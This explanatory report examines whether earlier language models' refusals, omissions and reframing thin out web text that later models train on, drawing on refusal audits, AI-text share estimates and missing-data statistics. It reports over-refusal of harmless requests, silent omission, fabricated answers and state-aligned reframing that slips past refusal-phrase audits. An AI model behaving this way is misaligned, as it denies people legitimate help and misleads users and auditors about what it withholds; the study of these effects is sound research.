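# What successor models learn from gaps left by earlier models' refusals and avoidance

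## How could one model's refusal leave a gap in the next model's training text?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the program gradually adjusts its internal settings to better predict each next word in a very large body of text, called the corpus, which comes mostly from the public web. The result is a base model, which continues any text a user gives it and already contains most of the knowledge about the world that the finished model will have. During post-training, developers train the base model on sample answers and on scores for its own attempts until it behaves like an assistant.

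Assistants also decline some requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for instructions on making explosives, which post-trained models refuse but base models might not. A refusal is an explicit statement by a model that it will not or cannot answer. Avoidance is harder to spot because the model does answer, but omits something, softens it or steers towards another subject without saying so.

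Refusals and avoidance matter beyond the conversation in which they happen because models now help write the web pages that developers collect for the next training corpus. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. A successor model, meaning a later model trained on text that earlier, publicly deployed models helped shape, could therefore encounter less material on topics those models declined to discuss. Such missing or reduced material is a gap. It is still unclear whether these gaps exist at all and whether they would make a successor worse, partly because there are many steps between a refusal and a successor's training.

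### How a model learns to decline

OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle the result could be. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical values needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered completely when the request was phrased as a dry calculation, but gave a one-line refusal when it was phrased as a question about how to light the charge, with the same list of values.

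For GPT-5, the company changed training to score each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and to reward the model with their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. An answer that seriously breaks the content policy has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare "no" gets little reward because *h* is low. The model does better with an answer that stays inside the policy and still helps in some way. For example, GPT-5 responded to the fireworks calculation by withholding the values, naming the relevant safety standards, pointing to the manufacturer's data sheet and offering to draw up a checklist for suppliers.

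Models refuse some subjects more often than others. Rager, Wendler and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that models refused topics ranging from illegal activities to professional advice and politics. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked three models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, often refused topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel, with no announcement from OpenAI. Repeating an encyclopedia is a mild test, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse real requests, but they show that refusal varies by topic, model and month.

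### One request, followed to the corpus

Suppose someone writing a web guide for firework-display crews asks GPT-5 for a firing-circuit calculation, and the model withholds the values. The writer can look them up in a data sheet, try another model, leave the section out, or paste in the model's general advice. Months after the guide goes online, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may collect it. The developer of a new model then filters the collected pages to remove duplicates, spam and unwanted subjects. The pages that remain are used for pretraining, so if the guide is kept, the new model trains on it along with other pages on firing circuits.

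Write *x* for the detailed guide that the writer would have published without the refusal. Its selection probability π(*x*), the chance that it ends up in the corpus, is a product of four chances:

π(*x*) = P(written) × P(published, if written) × P(collected, if published) × P(kept, if collected)

One refusal lowers the first factor for one text, which hardly matters, since data sheets and older guides still carry the values. Repeated refusals are more worrying. A few companies' models serve a very large number of writers, and each model applies much the same policy to all of them, so the first factor keeps falling for the same kind of *x*. (A loss spread evenly across every kind of text, which statisticians call missing completely at random, would shrink the corpus without skewing it.) The formula also leaves out any text that replaces the missing guide, and sometimes that replacement is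 the larger problem.

### Five routes

The most obvious route is that nobody writes the text. The firework writer drops the section. This can happen only to people who depend on the model for substance, not just prose, and OpenAI's rules limit it further. Under the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should generally translate, summarise or rephrase sensitive text that the user supplies, since the user already has it. In practice, models sometimes refuse even then, and the refusals Dai and colleagues counted were refusals to repeat text in the prompt. How much text is lost this way depends on how often refused writers give up instead of looking elsewhere, which nobody seems to have measured.

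The writer may instead publish what the model did supply, so a thin or hedged text takes the place of a detailed one. The Model Spec forbids a recipe for methamphetamine with quantities and temperatures but permits a general overview of the drug, its components, its dangers and the law. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's policy now allows broad overviews of car thieves' methods, where it once required an outright refusal. This is better for the person asking, and the team's experiments found large gains in helpfulness. A future corpus will probably have fewer missing pages as a result, but more vague ones, which are harder to notice because they seem to cover the topic.

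People also publish refusals, either by pasting a chatbot's reply into a web page without reading it or by posting it to complain. The corpus then contains a question followed by a model declining to answer it. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, hints that this matters. It reports a test in which three base models, which had had no separate safety training, were given 100 harmful requests, and replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" were counted as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, against 90% for their post-trained versions. Leaked chatbot text is one possible cause, but it cannot be the only one, because LLaMA 1, whose corpus predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, in short, blunt sentences unlike a chatbot's. People write "sorry, I can't help with that" often enough for a model to learn it from them, so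 the leaked text may explain the style of the newer models' refusals better than it explains why they refuse.

In a fourth route, people ask a model privately what they would once have asked on a public forum, so the exchange never becomes web text, even if the model refuses nothing. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) warned that this could leave future models short of data. They estimated that after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 16% relative to Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. By July 2026, the site's monthly question count was 99.3% below its peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, but that peak was in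 March 2014, so chatbots cannot account for the whole fall.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed more than two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. Among Python questions, basic ones fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions may also have fallen. Nearly all of the drop in easy questions came from topics on which the site already held plenty of material, which is mildly reassuring if a training corpus includes the old archive. The shift towards advanced questions also suggests, as a testable guess, that asking chatbots privately and being refused by them could have opposite effects on public text. If people keep posting the problems a chatbot cannot solve, they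 may also keep posting the ones it refuses to answer, and refused subjects would then hold up better in public text than ordinary ones.

Outside programming, the effect may not exist. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice with 90 hobby communities. Posting in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they reran the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, it produced spurious effects as large as the published ones, which casts some doubt on the earlier estimates. However, their main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the lost Stack Overflow exchanges may have moved into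 private chats and companies' training data. If so, a developer that trains on its own users' chats would not have the gap that its competitors have.

Lastly, a model can shape a successor's corpus directly. Commenters under *Base LLMs refuse too* quote the technical report on Qwen2, a Chinese model whose developers used Qwen models to filter out low-quality pages and write new pretraining text. If the model used for filtering or writing is wary of a subject, that wariness can enter the corpus without any user ever seeing a refusal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes doing something similar on purpose, by turning web pages with the worst harm scores into dialogues in which an assistant declines and using them as pretraining data.

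Pretraining filters and guardrails, which are programs that screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs, can block the same kinds of text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters and three guardrails over sentences from a public web archive. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, caught 38.1% and 21.5% respectively. Two human annotators would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged sentences they read. The team did not train a model on the filtered text, but the implication for π(*x*) is that a sentence a guardrail tends to block in one model's output is also less likely to enter the next model's corpus.

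### What a gap could do to a successor

One possible effect is that the successor cannot give the firing values because too few pages in its training text included them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, note that a model cannot produce information missing from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. One way to test for this is to paste the data sheet into the prompt. If the model lacked only the information, it should now answer correctly.

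A successor can also form a false belief when it has read enough to make an estimate but what it read is one-sided. If most surviving pages treat firing circuits as too dangerous to discuss, the successor may greatly overestimate how often they misfire and state its figure confidently.

The successor may also have the values and still decline to give them, or talk around them, because its corpus pairs such questions with refusals. This disposition to refuse or avoid can exist without any ignorance. *Base LLMs refuse too* identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work in LLaMA 1. The Qwen and Gemma results show that refusing can be switched off, but not how much the models know about what they had refused to answer, because the paper counted refusal phrases rather than correct answers.

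It is hard to tell from outside why a model refuses. In July 2026 an Associated Press story, reposted on Slashdot as *New Free Speech Concern*, reported on chatbots that would not criticise the leaders of repressive regimes. The board behind the underlying report could not determine why. It suggested that the models might have absorbed a bias from their training data, or the companies might have weighed their legal and commercial risks.

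### The links nobody has measured

Researchers have counted models' refusals and tested base models, but they have done very little work on the steps between. No one has published figures on what writers do after a model refuses them, or on whether enough of the resulting text survives crawling and filtering to be significant beside everything people have written on the same subject. As far as the published literature to early December 2026 shows, no one has followed the whole path from refusal to corpus to successor either. The closest discussion is a paragraph in Vanmassenhove's (2025) position paper, *Losing our Tail, Again*, which argues that omissions in model-written text risk becoming permanent as later models train on it. That argument is more about rare linguistic forms and cultural references than about refused subjects.

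Outsiders would struggle to do the study. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) points out that a developer can release a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, without releasing its training data. A large developer could do the study because it has both the chat logs and the training data.

For now, most of the evidence comes from two related cases. In the first, developers deliberately remove a subject from the corpus. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* screened pretraining text for material that could help with biological weapons. Around 90% of documents passed a blocklist, and a small classifier, trained partly on text written by Meta's Llama 3.3, checked those that contained two or more blocked terms. The researchers then trained several models from scratch. Because researchers in such experiments know what they removed and can train a comparison model on the full text, they can isolate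 how a gap in the corpus affects the successor. But a filter like this aims to remove nearly all of one narrow subject, while refusals would probably reduce the coverage of many subjects slightly.

State censorship, the suppression of text by a government, is a messier comparison but closer in scale. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the public text available in that script is already shaped by censorship. The gap passed from the web into models whose developers had no part in the censorship and may not have intended to reproduce it. The refusal hypothesis predicts this kind of transfer. The comparison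 is limited because a censor can punish writers and fill the gap with an official version, whereas a writer whom a chatbot refuses can still use other sources.

Text can also be missing from a corpus because publishers block AI companies' crawlers. Bouchaud (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that they do so unevenly, which may tilt corpora towards low-quality or polarised pages. Anyone who finds little text on a subject would have to rule out this cause before attributing the gap to an earlier model's refusals.

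## How much web text do models write, and what do they leave out?

Models' refusals can reduce web coverage of a subject only if models write a fair amount of the web. The size of the reduction depends on the share of new text they write and how often they refuse or avoid the subject while writing it. Researchers now have usable estimates of that share, though the estimates differ more than their headline figures suggest. Refusal rates come from tests, mostly on political subjects, and nobody knows how well they predict what happens when people use models to draft web pages.

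### The share of pages written with AI

Researchers estimate the share of web text written by models by running pages through a detector, a program that looks for statistical differences between model-written and human prose. Four groups published results in 2026. A Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web that developers commonly use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at pages as the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and list-style posts.

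| Study | Sample | Detector and rule | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages from 49 snapshots, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram, score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% of the July 2026 snapshot; 35% of its pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on English ones, with a correction for errors | 24% of the August 2026 snapshot |
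| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages in 33 monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3, on each page's longest paragraph | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles and listicles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks; most of the article must look AI-written | 49.9% in early 2026 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from mixing old pages with new ones. A snapshot of the web includes many pages that predate chatbots, so AI's share of all online text is lower than its share of new text. This is why Pew Research Center's figure rises from 10% to 35% when the count includes only pages dated after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The 35% is less certain because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. Dolezal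 and colleagues also arrived at 35%, but their figure is for pages that first appeared around mid-2025, while Pew's covers nearly four years of pages, so the match is partly a coincidence.

Graphite's figure is higher mainly because it covers articles and listicles, which companies can generate cheaply to attract search traffic. The result shouldn't be generalized to product pages, forums or manuals. In the agency's own checks, each detector flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite had generated for the test. Graphite did not test generated drafts that a person had reworked, which are probably harder to detect.

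The agency also found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *The uneven rise* shows no such plateau across the whole web, where the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year afterwards. New pages displacing old ones would explain continued growth but not faster growth, so AI text is probably also spreading on pages other than articles.

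The harder disagreement to explain is between Pew and *The uneven rise*, which used the same detector on the same archive a month apart. Among pages in English the gap is wider than the table suggests: 10% against 32.8%. Part of it comes from correcting for the detector's mistakes, which Pew did not do. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones. If the true AI share is θ, the flagged share *p* is

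*p* = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f*, which gives θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, page length and type of site. The researchers estimated *f* from pages crawled before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and *s* from test collections of known origin. In those tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Combining that with Pew's false-alarm rate of about 1% gives (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or roughly 13%, which is still far below 32.8%.

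The two teams also set the detector differently. In *The uneven rise*, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's sample, so it probably also picked up more lightly edited pages in later years. If Pew's setting is stricter, it may miss more than 28% of AI text, and Pew's 13% would be too low. *The uneven rise* also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes, so the safest estimate is that AI text appears on between a tenth and a third of English pages.

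The interval around the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Binoculars barely distinguished AI pages from human ones on the real web, so the estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram. In a test on languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text, which makes the 17.0% estimate for non-English pages especially dependent on the correction.

Most of the AI text is on sites that few others link to. The researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites linking to it. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. In the bottom tier, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two lowest tiers accounted for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. About 6% of government and university pages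 contained AI text, compared with 29.5% of pages on .com addresses. A developer whose filters favour well-linked or institutional sites would therefore get less AI text than the raw web contains.

All four studies include in their figures at least some text that a person wrote and a model then edited. A model has less opportunity to leave out content when it edits finished text, so the share of text that refusals could have affected is probably smaller than the detectors' figures imply.

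### Are people writing less in public?

Refusals would matter more if people were also writing less themselves, as they clearly are on Stack Overflow. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 new questions in December 2025, down 78% in a year, and PPC Land reported only 1,442 in July 2026. The decline began long before chatbots, so studies that try to isolate ChatGPT's effect find a smaller drop. In a 2024 paper, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raised their estimate of that drop from 16% to 25%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that they found the largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages.

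Answers have also fallen, which may be worse for a successor model because an unanswered question adds little to a corpus. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) separates the site's knowledge "consumers" from its "producers". After ChatGPT's release, producers wrote substantially fewer answers. Consumers asked less and seemed to answer more, but the apparent increase was partly due to many occasional answerers stopping altogether. Those who kept answering averaged 2.75 answers after the release, compared with 2.77 before it.

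The number of questions fell similarly on a smaller forum for developers on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) counted 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. Some of the trouble again came earlier, as the share of accepted answers written by members with scores of 10,000 or more fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

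The paper describes the forum's archive after 2022 as a filtered sample, in which each question represents a need that an assistant did not meet. The questions do seem harder to resolve, since 15.1% now include an error trace, up from 10.2%. Some may be requests that an assistant refused, but the researchers did not check for this.

Outside programming, the evidence conflicts. Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline in Reddit's advice communities, and their data rule out a fall as large as the 8.3% that Gao and Hahn had earlier estimated for such communities. There is good evidence that people are posting less on programming forums, but not much that they are writing less in public overall.

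### What models decline to write

The widest range of refusal rates comes from questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions, generally repeating each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' refusal rates ranged from 0%, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, to 2.8%.

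The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so it is hard to attribute to a general weakness in the Chinese models. But Pan and Xu caution that such a comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Models also refused some harmless requests, an error researchers call over-refusal. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

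Models refuse plain requests for information about politicians far less often. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers sorted these by likely origin. An error message, or a canned reply that recurs word for word, suggests that a separate filter produced it. A refusal the model words itself more likely comes from its training, although some of these may be honest admissions that the model did not know the person.

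Google's Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters on than with most of them off, though the two runs used different versions of the model. Users of one company's models may therefore see different refusal rates depending on the product and its settings.

The average also hides differences between models. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian and most often when asked about people born in Russia, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. If people tend to write with models from their own country, the resulting gaps in a corpus would be largest in local-language text about local politics, where an English-language audit would miss them.

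Both audits concern politics, so their rates may not apply to biology, drugs or computer security, where developers have other reasons to refuse. The models they tested are also old by late 2026 standards. The newest in Pan and Xu's tests date from 2025, and Noels and colleagues used the previous generation.

### What models leave out or replace

An answer can fail without being a refusal. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. The rate was 6% to 10% for the GPT models, 8.32% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and about 22% for DeepSeek. These answers followed three patterns:

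- **Refutation:** the model disputes the question. One replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist.
- **Avoidance:** the model omits the central facts. One described China's management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
- **Fabrication:** the model invents an answer. One called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

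Some of the fabrication may be ordinary error, since models also invent things about people they know little about. Whatever the cause, if someone published these answers, avoidance would at first leave out a fact, while fabrication would replace it with a false one.

Counting silent omissions is harder than counting refusals because it requires a standard for what an answer should contain. Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as that standard. If answers from at least 80% of the models accused a person of a certain crime, a model whose answer left it out was counted as omitting it. In the group born in "other developed countries", 310 people had at least one crime that met this threshold, and GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of them. Omission and refusal seldom went together. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model from Baidu, refused few requests about Chinese figures but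 omitted a lot from its answers.

Agreement between models is a weak standard for measuring what they leave out. If most models omit the same fact, it never becomes part of the consensus, so the test cannot detect that it is missing. But omissions shared by all the popular models are the most likely to leave a gap in a successor's corpus. The test also tended to penalise models that write short answers, and for some groups models rarely agreed on crimes, doing so for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China.

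More recent work suggests that models may be replacing refusals with answers that are harder to recognise as censorship. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images. They used 200 images on politically sensitive topics (some were altered versions of famous photographs) and text prompts that only named a subject. For each of the 21,708 answers, they recorded separately whether the model refused and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by describing a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade.

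Across four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the share of answers with this official framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and then 4.6%. The typical answer also became about four times as long. A search for refusal phrases, the usual quick way to audit a model, found only 4.6% of the reframed answers across all nine models.

The trend is only suggestive, because it comes from one company and the versions differ in size and, in the last case, in architecture. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the labels behind these figures, and on a sample of 200 answers it found fewer than half of the cases that a majority of three human experts identified. The true rates are therefore probably higher, but it is hard to say by how much, because the experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing.

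Reframing would add text on a subject to a corpus rather than make the subject rarer, but the text would give the official account in place of the facts. OpenAI's partial answers serve a different purpose but create a similar problem for anyone counting refusals, because the count can fall while models still withhold the same details.

There is weak evidence that AI text is making the web more uniform and more positive. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive tone. Monthly samples with more AI text were also more uniform and more positive overall, but did not contain significantly more factual errors. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 could produce the same monthly correlations. The positive tone could mean that models avoid unpleasant subjects, or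 only that people use them to write marketing copy, which is positive whether a person or a model writes it.

### A rough size for the loss

A simple formula shows how the share of AI text and the refusal rate combine. Suppose models would write a share *a* of the new text on a subject, but refuse at rate *r*, while human writing is unchanged. People still supply 1 − *a* of the original amount and models supply *a*(1 − *r*). If other text fills the space, the subject's frequency in new text falls to

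(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*) = 1 − *ar*

of its former level. With *a* = 0.35, as in the studies of new pages, and *r* = 0.6, close to BaiChuan's rate, the subject falls to 79%. With *a* = 0.10, Pew's figure for all pages, it falls to 94%. The table adds the 3.3% refusal rate from Noels and colleagues and the extreme case in which models refuse every request.

| AI share of text, *a* | *r* = 0.033 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 |
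|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.7% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.24 | 99.2% | 86% | 76% |
| 0.35 | 98.8% | 79% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 98.4% | 70% | 50% |

These inputs are illustrative. BaiChuan does not write a third of the web, and its 60% refusal rate comes from questions that Pan and Xu picked largely because the Chinese government suppresses their subjects. Refusal rates in tests can also overstate how much material goes unpublished, because refused writers have other ways to get it. If a share *w* of refused writers publish the material anyway, the result becomes 1 − *ar*(1 − *w*). If half of them do, the result rises from 79% to about 90%.

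Older text reduces the loss further. If only a quarter of a successor's corpus is new, a 21% fall in new text on a subject reduces the corpus's total text on that subject by about 5%. Pew's 10% already includes old pages, so it does not need this adjustment. The AI share also varies with the subject. A subject that people read about mainly on government sites, where *a* is about 0.06, would keep 96% of its coverage even at a refusal rate of 60%.

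Omission could easily matter more than refusal. If models leave a particular detail out of a share *o* of the answers they do give, its frequency falls to 1 − *a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*o*] of what it would otherwise be. With *a* = 0.35, the 3.3% refusal rate for *r*, and GPT-4o's 9% omission rate as a stand-in for *o*, the result is about 96%. Refusals account for 1.2 points of that loss and omissions for 3.0. This calculation is also loose, because the 9% is for one model and one group of people, and because human writers leave things out as well, so only omissions beyond those people would have made themselves should count.

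The assumption that human writing is unchanged fails for programming forums, but models seldom refuse programming questions, so the losses there have little to do with refusals. The formula also covers only one generation, and losses could build up if each successor also refused. Its biggest limitation is that it treats all text on a subject as interchangeable. A corpus that loses a random fifth of its pages on a protest still contains much the same account of it, but losing even a twentieth may change that account if those pages held most of the eyewitness reports.

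## Which kinds of missing text distort what a model learns?

How much a gap distorts what a successor model learns depends on which texts are missing as well as how many. Statisticians have classified missing data along these lines since the 1970s, mostly for surveys and medical trials, and their definitions apply to text with some adjustments.

Suppose that, without any refusals, people would publish 1,000 accounts of using a product, 600 calling it risky and 400 calling it safe. A successor trained on all of them would learn that 60% of accounts call it risky. If some accounts never reach the corpus, that figure may or may not change.

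### Three kinds of missing data

Let *Y* be all the data someone set out to collect, *Y*ₒ the observed part and *Y*ₘ the missing part. An indicator *R* equals 1 for each observed item and 0 for each missing one. The missingness mechanism is the probability of a particular pattern of gaps given the data, P(*R* | *Y*ₒ, *Y*ₘ). Carpenter and Kenward (2005) use this notation in *Missing value jargon* to set out the standard definitions.

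Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mechanism does not depend on the data at all:

P(*R* | *Y*ₒ, *Y*ₘ) = P(*R*)

If a server fault deletes a random half of the accounts, about 300 risky and 200 safe ones remain. The risky share is still 60%, so the loss does not skew the data toward either verdict. But the successor has less to learn from, especially about rare details. A detail that appears in only three accounts has about a one-in-eight chance of disappearing.

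Data are missing at random (MAR) if the mechanism depends only on what was observed:

P(*R* | *Y*ₒ, *Y*ₘ) = P(*R* | *Y*ₒ)

The name is misleading, because the losses can follow a strong pattern. Suppose half the accounts are forum posts (400 risky, 100 safe) and half are news items (200 risky, 300 safe). If 80% of the forum posts disappear, whatever their verdict, 80 risky and 20 safe posts remain. The share of all accounts that call the product risky falls from 60% to 46.7% (280 of 600), but it is still 80% on the forum and 40% in the news. Carpenter and Kenward give the example of a survey in which richer people are less willing to state their income, so the average answer is too low. But if the surveyors know everyone's property tax band, and willingness does not vary with income within a band, the average for each band is right.

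Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of being missing depends on the missing content even after accounting for everything observed. In *Missing Data in Signal Processing & Machine Learning*, Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sensor that fails to report values above a threshold. In the product example, suppose 75% of the risky accounts disappear from both venues and none of the safe ones do. That leaves 150 risky and 400 safe accounts, so the risky share falls to 27.3%. This time the shares within each venue are wrong too.

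| Loss | Accounts left | Risky share overall | On the forum | In the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| MCAR: half of all accounts | 500 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| MAR: 80% of forum posts | 600 | 46.7% | 80% | 40% |
| MNAR: 75% of risky accounts | 550 | 27.3% | 50% | 14.3% |

Each loss removes between 400 and 500 accounts, but the effects are very different. A 75% loss is far larger than refusals are likely to cause. If models write 35% of new text, and refuse 60% of requests for risky accounts but none for safe ones, the risky share would fall from 60% to 54.2% by the 1 − *ar* formula. At a refusal rate of 3.3%, it would fall only to 59.7%.

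### When analysts can ignore the mechanism

Rubin defined MAR in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), where he asked when an analyst can get correct results without modelling why data are missing. Before then, analysts usually assumed that the losses were totally random, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018).

Let θ be the quantity the analyst wants to know, such as the true share of risky accounts, and let ψ describe how the losses happen. To get the probability of what the analyst sees, one adds up the possibilities for the missing part, *y*ₘ:

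Σ *f*(*y*ₒ, *y*ₘ | θ) P(*R* | *y*ₒ, *y*ₘ, ψ)

Under MAR, the second factor is the same for every *y*ₘ, so it comes outside the sum. The rest adds up to the probability of the observed data alone:

P(*R* | *y*ₒ, ψ) × *f*(*y*ₒ | θ)

Only the last term contains θ, so the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable is the same with or without a model of the losses. Statisticians then call the mechanism "ignorable". Carpenter and Kenward stress that the missing data still cannot be ignored. In the forum example, the analyst has to know how many accounts are missing from each venue, and can then combine 80% and 40% in equal parts to recover 60%. Counting only the surviving accounts gives 46.7%.

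Rubin also required θ and ψ to be "distinct". *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) defines two parameters as distinct when any possible value of one can occur with any possible value of the other. Refusals might break this condition. If a developer trains its model to refuse more often when a product really is dangerous, the refusal rate is evidence of danger, and an analyst who ignores the mechanism loses that evidence.

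A bigger problem is that nobody can confirm MAR from the observed data. A corpus with 150 risky and 400 safe accounts could equally be what remains of the original 1,000 after most of the risky ones disappeared, or of a different 1,000, only 273 of them risky, after a random 45% disappeared. The observed data can sometimes rule out MCAR, for instance by showing heavier losses on the forum, but choosing between MAR and MNAR takes outside knowledge of how the accounts were lost.

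Researchers also use "missing at random" in two senses, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013). Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred. For example, GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, so its answers automatically meet Rubin's definition. That doesn't show which answers would be missing if the model began to refuse.

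### What a successor learns from the text that remains

Developers have no list of the pages that refusals prevented, so they train on the text that exists. Statisticians call this a complete-case analysis. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among everything people would have published without the refusals, and let *R* = 1 if it reaches the corpus, which happens with probability π(*x*). By Bayes' rule, the texts in the corpus have the distribution

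*p*(*x* | *R* = 1) = *p*(*x*)π(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*′)π(*x*′)

The sum is over all possible texts and equals the share of text that survives, 0.55 in the MNAR example. Pretraining trains a model to give high probability to the texts it sees, and the best-scoring model is one whose probabilities match *p*(*x* | *R* = 1). Collecting more text in the same way brings the model closer to this selected distribution, not to *p*(*x*).

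Some of what the model learns can still be correct. Split each text into its context, *c*, such as the venue or the question, and what it says, *y*. Within one context, the surviving texts have the distribution

*p*(*y* | *c*, *R* = 1) = *p*(*y* | *c*)π(*c*, *y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′ | *c*)π(*c*, *y*′)

If selection depends only on the context, π is the same for every *y*, so it cancels and leaves the true *p*(*y* | *c*). This is why losing most of the forum posts did not change the share within either venue. If selection also depends on *y*, π does not cancel, and the model learns the wrong proportions.

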